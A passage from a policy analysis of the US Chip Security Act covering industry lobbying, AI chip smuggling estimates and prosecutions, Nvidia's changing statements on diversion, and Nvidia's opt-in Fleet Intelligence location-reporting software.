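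The version the committee approved in March 2026 met several of the associations' objections with its choice of methods and longer first deadline. FDD Action also lists a "robust stakeholder engagement process" for writing the rules and a yearly assessment of how foreign chips compare with American ones. However, the technology assessment it mentions still concerns later enhancements.

Huizenga's June text required a study before any rule. Commerce would have 210 days to analyse costs and recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible, cost-effective and able to detect smuggling. It would have to propose a rule by day 270 and finalise it within a year of enactment. The rule could require only measures consistent with the recommendations. If the study found that location pings weren't ready, Commerce could rely on inspections and company attestations.

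This is most of what the associations had asked for, on a much faster schedule. The June text doesn't name NIST, but NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary could give it the job without a new law. The lack of a required field trial is a more serious omission. Commerce could complete the study by consulting experts and reading existing research, which would leave the associations' main complaint unanswered. The limit to techniques feasible on the day of enactment would also rule out any better method NIST developed during the study.

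### How the associations' demands hardened

The associations moved away from the July 2025 proposal as Congress moved towards it. SIA had joined a request for a specific review that July, but in early March 2026 it said that it "cannot support" blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). Its president, John Neuffer, offered only to explore approaches with Congress. He didn't mention NIST, or the inspections that the committee's drafts had allowed since summer 2025.

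"Potentially infeasible" is a stronger claim than "untested", and SIA's best-known member, Nvidia, reportedly contradicted it. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course implement the bill's measures. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. If his account is right, Congress had less need of a study on whether Nvidia could build a check, but it would still need one on whether the check could withstand smugglers.

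TechNet's criticism was milder. Its president, Linda Moore, issued an undated statement before a House Foreign Affairs Committee markup, where members amend and vote on bills. She asked for export controls that were targeted, effective and aligned with those of allies, and said some of the bills under consideration fell short. She didn't name the Chip Security Act or ask for testing.

ITI raised an objection that testing could not settle. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published the week before the committee's vote, Flynn accepted that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are. He objected to the government requiring it, because foreign customers would see the requirement as a sign of American control and might buy elsewhere. Even if NIST showed that a ping was accurate and secure, a customer might still dislike the law requiring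 it. Flynn wanted Congress to give BIS more money and staff instead. He also criticized the bill's reference to workload verification, which Huizenga later removed in his June text.

In his June testimony, Flynn said Congress should not do BIS's job by writing the details of export controls into statute, where they would stay for years. That is a reasonable objection to a law that bans particular chips, but it applies poorly to the Chip Security Act, which leaves most technical choices to Commerce. Flynn also asked Congress to increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests AI models and develops security standards. But when discussing the Chip Security Act, he didn't suggest that the center, or any other part of NIST, test location checks.

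Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by September ITI had asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to strip the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills from the NDAA, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in global markets. Huizenga had offered his study-first text more than two months earlier, though the Senate package may have used different wording.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, supported all three bills and left ITI over its efforts to block them, including the letter. ITI responded that its position reflected a broad consensus of its members, which include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the bills because it competes with Chinese AI labs that want the same chips, but its departure shows that not every company ITI had represented agreed with the association's position.

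The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reported that ITI was still on record against the three measures in November, arguing that they could undermine competitiveness and complicate export control policy. Flynn had testified in June before the committee chaired by Tim Scott, who later endorsed the bills.

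## Where AMD, server makers and tracking companies stand

An association's letter shows what its members will tolerate, but Anthropic's departure from ITI suggests that it isn't a reliable guide to any one company's view. AMD and the big server makers have said much less in their own names than Nvidia has. Most of what they have disclosed is in their quarterly lobbying reports. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company to list the bills it lobbied on, the parts of government it contacted and its total spending, but not whether it supported or opposed a bill or how much it spent on each one.

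### AMD

AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips, and a location rule would cover its most advanced products too. AMD appears to have made no public statement for or against location checks.

AMD (2025) reported $590,000 of lobbying for the first quarter of 2025, before Congress had a bill to consider, and mentioned export controls only in general terms. By the third quarter, the total had reached $1.47 million and the company was naming the Chip Security Act, according to Quiver Quantitative, a website that publishes lobbying data. AMD (2026) reported $1.67 million for the fourth quarter and named the bill again. Its fourth-quarter list of agencies included BIS, which would enforce a location rule. BIS was not on the first-quarter list.

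AMD's spending nearly tripled, but location checks may not account for the whole increase. By the end of the year the company was also lobbying on the annual defence bill and on the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The list of agencies covers everything AMD raised under "Science/Technology", so it doesn't show that anyone discussed location checks with BIS. AMD named the location-check bill under that heading and not under trade, where it reported no specific legislation. Its lobbyists may have seen the bill as a question of chip design, or the heading may only reflect how somebody filled in the form.

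There is more reporting on AMD's lobbying over sales to China, which is a separate matter. Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) relays a Politico report from late September that the two companies were pressing the White House and Commerce officials to get China provisions in the NDAA removed or softened. One target was the AI Overwatch Act. AMD has money at stake because in January 2026 Commerce began considering licences to sell its MI325X chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

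The companies reportedly argued that cutting China off would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. That argument is about who may buy chips, not whether a seller should check that a chip bound for Malaysia has stayed there. A company could want to sell more to China and still welcome location checks elsewhere, especially if it believed the sponsors' promise of looser controls in return.

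Mills adds that the companies' targets included "proposed modifications to the Chip Security Act". This is the closest thing to a reported AMD position on tracking, but it is weak evidence. Mills doesn't say what the modifications were, and AMD could have opposed a stricter version of the bill while accepting a milder one. The account is also second-hand and doesn't distinguish AMD from Nvidia, which may have cared much more about the modifications.

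A location law wouldn't affect Nvidia and AMD equally. Nvidia already has location software for its chips. If Commerce required pings, AMD would need its own software, and it would probably do better under a common standard than under a rule modelled on Nvidia's system.

### Why the law matters to server makers

Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Super Micro come between chip designers and final users in the supply chain, and may be the ones who export the finished servers. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind CSET's report on tracking, pointed out in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each sale along the way is another opportunity for smuggling.

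The early versions of the bill, including the August 2025 text among the House Rules Committee's papers, required whoever held the export licence to report signs of diversion. If Dell shipped a server abroad under its own licence, Dell would have to report, even though Nvidia had designed the chips. A distributor that needed a licence to pass the server on would have the same duty.

This becomes more awkward once a failed check can trigger a report. Suppose Super Micro exports servers to a distributor in Malaysia, which sells them to a local data centre, and sixteen GPUs later stop answering pings. Nvidia may notice first if its software does the checking, but Super Micro has the export licence, the distributor knows the customer, and only the data centre knows whether two eight-GPU servers have broken down or been removed from the building. Someone has to combine this information before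 reporting to BIS, and Huizenga's June 2026 text leaves Commerce to decide who.

Server makers would also have fewer ways to comply than a cloud company, because they couldn't use company attestation for servers they had sold and no longer controlled. Unless Commerce approved another method, they would have to send people to inspect the servers in customers' buildings or use pings, which depend on Nvidia's or AMD's cooperation.

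### What the server makers have disclosed

Dell has named the Chip Security Act in at least two lobbying reports, according to excerpts that Quiver Quantitative published. One report lists the bill both under technology, near a NIST programme for validating cryptographic modules, and under trade, beside tariffs and export licensing. Dell evidently saw the bill as both a technical and a commercial issue, but the excerpts don't show whether it wanted the bill to pass.

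There is even less evidence of HPE's position. Legis1, a service that publishes political news and data, lists it among the organisations engaged on the bill, along with Dell, AMD, Intel, TSMC, Arm and Google, but doesn't say which side they are on. Legis1 takes the breadth of the list as a sign that the bill hasn't provoked serious corporate opposition. That doesn't follow, because a company's presence on the list shows only that it got involved. The list includes both SIA, which publicly opposed the bill, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it.

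Legis1 doesn't name Super Micro, though it doesn't present its list as complete. The company has an obvious reason to care, since prosecutors indicted its co-founder in March 2026 over alleged diversion. That month the bill's lead sponsors asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start carrying out some of its anti-diversion provisions without waiting for Congress. In their letter, which Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026) published, they conceded that no tool is foolproof but argued that new methods would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind".

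This argument has some merit for server makers, because a company that can show where its servers went is in a much better position if it is investigated. But regular checks would also leave a record of every warning the company ignored, so how much peace of mind they bring depends on how it responds to the warnings.

### The hidden trackers

The server makers did have to answer questions about a different kind of tracking. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location devices in some shipments of AI chips to catch diversion to China and build cases against the people behind it. The article, which The Nation (Thailand) also ran as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic, who said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. American investigators have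 used location devices for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

Five more people in the server supply chain told Reuters that they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers. Two of them described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips. It had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Another person had seen videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro machines. Reuters couldn't establish how often the authorities used trackers. Nusca (2025) noted in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* that it remained unclear who installed the devices or where along the route.

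Dell replied that it was "not aware of a US Government initiative to place trackers in its product shipments". Super Micro said it doesn't disclose its security practices, and declined to comment on anything the authorities might have done. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." That didn't contradict the report, which was about devices officials had ordered. AMD didn't answer.

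None of these replies states a position on the Chip Security Act. The server makers may have had to be brief, since confirming the use of trackers could have tipped off smugglers, and complaining about it might have looked like siding with them. They may also have known very little, since investigators sometimes had a court order or a company's cooperation and sometimes acted without the companies' knowledge, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*.

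A hidden tracker can follow a suspicious shipment to a particular buyer, but only until somebody finds it, and The Decoder reports that resellers in China were already looking for trackers. A location check that pings the chip identifies it by an internal key, so unpacking the server or searching it for devices doesn't defeat the check. Supporters of mandatory checks can fairly cite the trackers' weakness as a reason to build location checks into chips.

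The trackers also complicate the industry's argument that a location law would make foreign customers suspicious of American hardware. News reports in August 2025 had already revealed that a Dell server might arrive with a US government tracker hidden inside. A location check that every customer knew about seems less alarming than a hidden tracker, although a customer could reasonably dislike both.

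### Companies that sell tracking

The clearest corporate support for the bill has come from tracking companies. On 18 June 2026, six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technologies sent congressional leaders a letter backing it, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), which cites NBC News. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), describes them as a coalition of technology-tracking firms.

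The six tracking companies argued that the bill would close important gaps in export controls and make American semiconductor companies more competitive. SIA had warned in March that complex and unproven security features could instead erode American competitiveness. The tracking companies could be right about competitiveness if location checks led to the looser export controls envisioned in Cotton's bill, but exporters would bear the cost of the checks whether or not controls were loosened.

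A mandate would create customers for anyone who can track or audit hardware. How much the six would earn depends largely on which methods Commerce chose. Chip designers could run most of a ping system themselves, and Nvidia already has the software, so outsiders might supply little more than the landmark servers. Inspections and inventories would probably bring in more outside business, because exporters would need staff in dozens of countries. The shipment trackers may therefore gain most from these methods, which add nothing to the chip.

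Nvidia and SIA's other members also have revenue to protect, so a financial interest is hardly a reason to ignore only one side. A better reason for caution is that tracking a shipment differs from tracking a chip. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were first in data centres outside China. Server companies had inspected the equipment there before somebody dismantled it and shipped it to China, so a shipment tracker would have recorded a correct delivery.

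*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology*, a February 2026 paper by GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, cites that report among its evidence and urges Congress to pass the bill. GeoComply sells software that checks where devices are, and says its technology is on more than 200 million of them. GeoComply and the fund acknowledge that exporters could use inspections, but expect the main method to be location verification by ping, the method closest to GeoComply's business.

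The paper argues that if banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can check locations for national security, chip companies can too. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) expects online financial companies to know where their users are, so that they don't serve people in sanctioned places, and recommends using location data to do this. According to the paper, US agencies have fined institutions billions of dollars for getting this wrong.

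The precedent shows that American companies can operate under a duty to check locations, but it's a weaker guide to whether customers would cooperate. An exchange can refuse each trade until the user's phone reports its location. A chip seller has usually been paid already, and because the bill doesn't include a kill switch, the chip keeps working even if it doesn't respond to a location check. However, a chip's signed and timed reply is much harder to fake than the location a phone reports.

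### Google and the AI developers

Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in May 2025 that the company already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google didn't respond to a request for comment.

This is good evidence that a very large operator finds such tracking practical and worth paying for. It is little evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, because Google owns the machines and has no reason to want their reported location to be wrong, as a smuggler would. Reuters didn't explain Google's method, which may resemble an inventory system more than a ping across the public internet.

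Google would probably find it easier than Dell to comply with the bill. It could ask to use company attestation for the chips in its own data centres, and its internal tracking could supply much of the evidence for the signed statements. AI developers would have even less to do. Anthropic, which backed the bill, buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, so its suppliers would do most of the compliance work.

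## Why supporters want a mandate and how Nvidia's account of smuggling changed

Google tracks its own chips because it wants to know where they are, but a company that has sold a chip may be better off not knowing. Supporters of the Chip Security Act therefore conclude that sellers won't look hard for smuggled chips unless a law makes them.

*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, quotes Tom Cotton as saying that keeping advanced chips from China "isn't about business, it's a national security issue". That explains why smuggling matters, but supporters of location checks also have to explain why existing enforcement fails.

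Supporters say BIS detects too little chip smuggling. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, has called smuggling to China "just a fact" and worried that the cases it catches are "just the tip of the iceberg", in remarks that the CAIS Action Fund also quotes. Sellers earn the same money whether a server stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen, so they have little financial reason to check. US export rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025) raises the possibility that Nvidia opposes checks because it is "afraid of what we'll find". The foundation, a think tank, offers no evidence about Nvidia's motives, but the financial incentive not to check exists regardless.

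Neither group explains why this calls for a law. If Dell insisted on location checks and a competitor didn't, smugglers would buy from the competitor, and so might honest customers who disliked being monitored. A law requiring checks from every exporter would keep careful companies from losing sales to less careful ones. Nvidia, for example, stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in June 2025, but a spokesperson later pointed out that the government had never put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. Other suppliers therefore had no such listing to warn them. The argument is stronger for server makers, which compete closely with each other, than for Nvidia, which has few rivals.

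### How much smuggling there is

Published totals for smuggled chips are estimates from models, because nobody has counted the chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence policy, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The CAIS Action Fund cites the 140,000 without the range, which makes the figure seem much more certain than it is.

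The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, measures the smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. It made two calculations:

- **Diversion:** Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then marked the total down for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The median was about 530,000.
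- **Resale:** It multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling somewhere between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median was about 700,000.

Averaging the two gave about 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power inside China.

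The range is wide mainly because Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its central guess was 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10%, the total for known cases would have to be multiplied by 10, but at 80% it would be multiplied by only 1.25. Two of the known cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the 282,000, and no court has established the figure for either.

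An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents falls well within Epoch AI's range. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's work, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Customs data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap. China doesn't forbid the trade, so importers there can declare the servers openly, while exporters in Malaysia have a reason to hide them. But customs figures often differ between countries for other reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the $3.2 billion difference doesn't measure how much was smuggled.

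Counts limited to documented shipments are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips named in the records.

The supporters' case doesn't depend on the median estimate being right. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $5 billion at the price per unit that Epoch AI's figures imply for the Super Micro servers.

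### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The Department of Justice (2026) charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations between President Trump's return to office and November 2026. Most of what is publicly known about smuggling methods comes from these cases, and much of it is still allegation.

The largest is the March 2026 case against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors say the three arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers from 2024 onwards to a Southeast Asian front company, which the indictment calls Company-1. The indictment alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China. It gives a value for diverted servers only for those sold between late April and mid-May 2025, about $510 million, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees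 and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The $2.5 billion is the value of all the sales, though people often describe it as the amount diverted.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and ordered audits. But prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, found a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had room for all its servers. In August 2025 the team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and that the real machines were already in China. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others were allegedly recorded using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.

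Sun agreed in November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Super Micro isn't a defendant and says the three deceived it too. Sun's plea makes the case much harder to dismiss as speculation, but it doesn't prove the charges against Liaw or establish how many servers reached China.

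The other American cases are much smaller:

- **Tampa:** Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia. Officials intercepted further shipments of newer H100 and H200 chips, investingLive (2025) reported. The buyer on paper was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal.
- **Los Angeles:** Two Chinese nationals face charges of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through Singapore and Malaysia, as investingLive (2025) reported that August. Prosecutors said the paperwork looked valid and neither destination required a licence at the time.
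- **Houston:** Workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that didn't exist. According to the Department of Justice, the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

EconoTimes reviewed five smuggling cases and found guilty pleas and judgments among them, although a court excluded key evidence in one. Epoch AI cites a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global as evidence that 1,776 chips reached China. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

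Nearly all of these cases involved forged or misleading documents, which supports the claim that paperwork isn't enough. Commerce's main response has been to require more licences. On 16 November 2026 it announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. BIS can now refuse a suspicious buyer in those countries, but it still has to rely on what the applicant tells it.

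### How Nvidia's account changed

In May 2025, the month Cotton introduced his bill, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* presented the bill as a challenge to prove that claim.

The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information had all published investigations of the Chinese black market in 2024, and some of their reporters had spoken to the sellers. Huang still said there was no evidence, rather than calling this evidence weak or saying that none of it implicated Nvidia's own customers. That same month, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.

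Nvidia put Megaspeed, a major customer, on its "no sell" list in June, within weeks of saying there was no evidence of diversion. Eighteen months later, Huang told senators that inspections of Megaspeed's data centres before that decision had raised concerns, because its staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

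Nvidia's public statements changed more slowly. After the Los Angeles charges in August 2025, the company stressed that even small exporters faced scrutiny and that diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates", according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Nvidia had previously argued that smuggling didn't happen, and was now arguing that it wasn't worthwhile. In December, the same month as the hair-dryer recording, Nvidia responded to The Information's report on DeepSeek's chips by calling such smuggling far-fetched but promising to pursue any tip.

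Huang first faced questions under oath on 1 December 2026, shortly after a brief absence as chief executive. In his prepared statement to House investigators, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. The two parties described his answers differently. According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but wouldn't say whether he stood by his 2025 remark. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted that some chips were diverted.

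Two days later, Huang removed that doubt when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happens after server makers have bought Nvidia's chips and sold the finished systems (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying when he said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. "It was not a lie," he replied, explaining that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But his 2025 statement covered diversion by anyone, and one customer's innocence wouldn't make it true. He may still have been careless rather than dishonest. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

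Huang's defence also helps the supporters' case. It depends on what Nvidia believed, and he told senators that the people who rent computing power from Nvidia's buyers are "not my customers". If Nvidia obeyed the law and large numbers of its chips were smuggled anyway, obeying the law isn't enough to stop smuggling. Supporters can accept his account of Nvidia's conduct and still conclude that sellers should be required to find out more.

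### The Megaspeed chips

Megaspeed's case shows how hard it is to find missing chips by visiting buildings. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

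The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. When the two departments described the investigation seventeen months later, they announced no charges and didn't say where the chips were.

Pings could have confirmed the location of every chip running in Malaysia in a fraction of a second, leaving a list of the chips Megaspeed still had to account for. They wouldn't have settled where those chips were, because a chip in an unopened box can't respond, whether the box is in Malaysia or Shenzhen.

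### Which cases location checks would have caught

Evidence of smuggling supports a location-check mandate only if the checks would catch smugglers, and that depends heavily on how the smugglers move the chips.

| Route | Inspection | Ping |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold to a front company abroad, as alleged in the Super Micro case | Allegedly failed twice | Very likely to raise an alarm |
| Data centre dismantled after passing inspection | Works only if inspectors return | Likely to raise an alarm at the next check |
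| Chips bought for supposed use in the United States, then smuggled out | Not required | Not required |
| Chips smuggled before the law takes effect | Too late | Mostly too late |
| Chips abroad that a Chinese company rents | Passes | Passes |

The Super Micro case is a strong argument for checking chips by ping rather than by inspection. A dummy server has no secret key and can't sign a reply, so none of the 2,107 dummies could have answered a ping, and the hair dryers wouldn't have changed that. But the bill would let Commerce accept inspections instead, and both the company's auditors and the government's inspectors were allegedly shown dummies. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an opinion piece, cites the hair dryers as a reason to pass the bill but doesn't mention that the bill would allow the kind of check they were meant to fool. Commerce could fix this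 by having inspectors switch on a sample of servers and request a signed reply from each chip.

A ping can reveal smuggling in time to stop further sales to the same buyer, though it can't recover servers already smuggled. Company-1 allegedly kept buying for more than a year, so an alarm after the first few shipments could have prevented most of the later ones. Bulk purchases like these, made through a foreign company, also account for most of the smuggling found so far, if the allegations against Super Micro's former staff and the suspicions about Megaspeed are right. They may be a smaller share of all smuggling, since large schemes are easier to notice.

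Location checks would do little to stop smugglers who buy chips inside the United States. Huizenga's June 2026 text exempts chips in the country, so nobody would check the location of a chip that was supposedly still in a Houston warehouse. Informants are more likely to expose these schemes. The Foundation for American Innovation also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected.

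The foundation hopes that a firmware update could also locate chips already abroad. That would work for honest owners, but a smuggler can refuse the update. Nvidia's policy is also to give diverted products no updates, so the location software wouldn't reach the chips it is most needed for.

Remote rental is the largest gap, since the chips never move. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and trained AI models on Nvidia chips there. Tom's Hardware reported that their company had previously rented the machines through a Singapore subsidiary, and that the data centre asked it to register a Malaysian one to avoid scrutiny.

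Such rentals are generally legal, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate. They may matter more than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of it from domestic chips and remote access. Tim Scott complained about remote access and smuggling together in his opening statement at the Huang hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If location checks made smuggling harder, some buyers would probably rent instead. The United States would still gain something, because nobody outside China can switch off a server in Shenzhen, but a data centre operator in Malaysia can cut off a tenant.

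## Nvidia's voluntary location-reporting software

A year before Huang told senators that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips, the company announced software that can indicate a chip's location. Nvidia later named it Fleet Intelligence. Customers install it on their own servers, mostly to find chips that are overheating, failing or idle. They can also use it to produce a signed list of their machines and their locations.

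### Two descriptions of the same software

Reuters revealed the software in December 2025, in a story that Free Malaysia Today ran as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia had been demonstrating the location feature privately for months, which fits Foster's account that its representatives thought such checks were feasible. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as well as other internet services can. The Deccan Chronicle's version of the story said the software would indicate which country a chip is operating in.

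The day after Reuters' first report, Nvidia published its own account, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. It said the software would help customers track power use, find hotspots, keep settings consistent and spot failing parts. It didn't mention smuggling or export controls. Location came up only because the dashboard could group machines into "compute zones", meaning machines enrolled at the same site. Nvidia also stressed that installing the software was optional, which matched the distinction Reber had drawn in August between acceptable optional software and an unacceptable kill switch.

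### What the customer installs and what Nvidia receives

Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. In *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, Nvidia offered it free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre GPUs. The software consists of a small program, called an agent, on the customer's server and a service that Nvidia runs on its own computers.

1. The customer downloads the agent and installs it on each server.
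2. The customer creates an enrolment token, a kind of temporary password, and uses it to connect the agent to the service. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the machine shows up on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.
3. The agent sends Nvidia regular readings of temperature, power, utilisation and errors, along with serial numbers, network addresses and software versions.
4. Once a day, or on request, the agent asks each newer GPU to sign a record of its firmware with a key inside the chip. This is attestation in the computing sense. A second Nvidia service compares the record with what it should be and returns a pass or a fail.

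Nvidia says the agent only reads data from the server. Customers can check what it sends, because Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone inspect and modify it. Nvidia has not promised to publish the code for the service, so outside researchers can see what data leaves the server but not how Nvidia turns it into a location.

The Nvidia official told Reuters that the feature would come to Blackwell chips first. At general release, the software supported Blackwell, the newer Vera Rubin generation and the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. A later version added Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, such as the A100, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation. But at release, attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Without attestation, the service cannot verify the serial number the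 agent sends, so a dishonest customer could modify the agent to send a false one. All the chips in the Tampa smuggling case were Ampere or Hopper models.

### How it works out a location

Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page shows that each machine's entry has fields for country, city, latitude and longitude, next to its public internet address. Nvidia doesn't explain on that page how it fills in the location fields. The claim that it measures delays comes from the official who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia may as well, or instead, look up the internet address in a database, as many websites do to estimate a visitor's location.

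The method matters if the customer is dishonest. A smuggler in Shenzhen could route a server's traffic through a rented computer in Singapore, so that the server appeared to have a Singaporean address. Measuring the delay would expose this only if Nvidia timed a signed reply from the chip. The daily integrity check produces a signed reply, but Nvidia describes that check as a test of the firmware and doesn't say that it times the reply. If Nvidia times only unsigned messages, the computer in Singapore could answer them itself.

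Customers can also enter a location themselves by editing the coordinates of a compute zone, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* page. The service stores these coordinates separately from each machine's location, so an auditor would need to know which of the two to read.

After the general release, Nvidia apparently added signed inventory reports, which it recommends for regulatory compliance and audits. According to Nvidia's *Reports* page, the customer downloads a list of machines with Nvidia's digital signature, and anyone can then verify that the list came from Fleet Intelligence and hasn't been changed. The signature doesn't show that the locations are right or that the list is complete. Customers can filter a report by compute zone before downloading it, so a company could leave out an entire data centre and still get a genuine signature on the rest. An auditor who compared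 the report with the exporter's list of serial numbers would notice the gap, but might miss it with the report alone.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

Honest operators have their own reasons to run Fleet Intelligence, because a failing GPU can ruin a long computation and an idle one wastes money. Customers who use the software to find these problems will probably keep it running and up to date. They would have little reason to do more than the minimum with a tracker they installed only because the law required it.

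Voluntary use also avoids a problem that a mandate would create for customers who find a security flaw. They can disconnect the agent with one command and reconnect it after Nvidia fixes the flaw, without anyone having to tell BIS. Nvidia has already made such fixes, since the release notes for version 1.2 list several security improvements. The design is also fairly cautious. By default, other computers can't send requests to the agent over the network, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page, and the agent opens its own connection to Nvidia to send data.

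Nvidia released the software five months after announcing it, whereas the first requirement under the later versions of the Chip Security Act would not be due until a year after enactment. Nvidia can also add support for another chip generation or a new kind of report without waiting for officials to write a rule.

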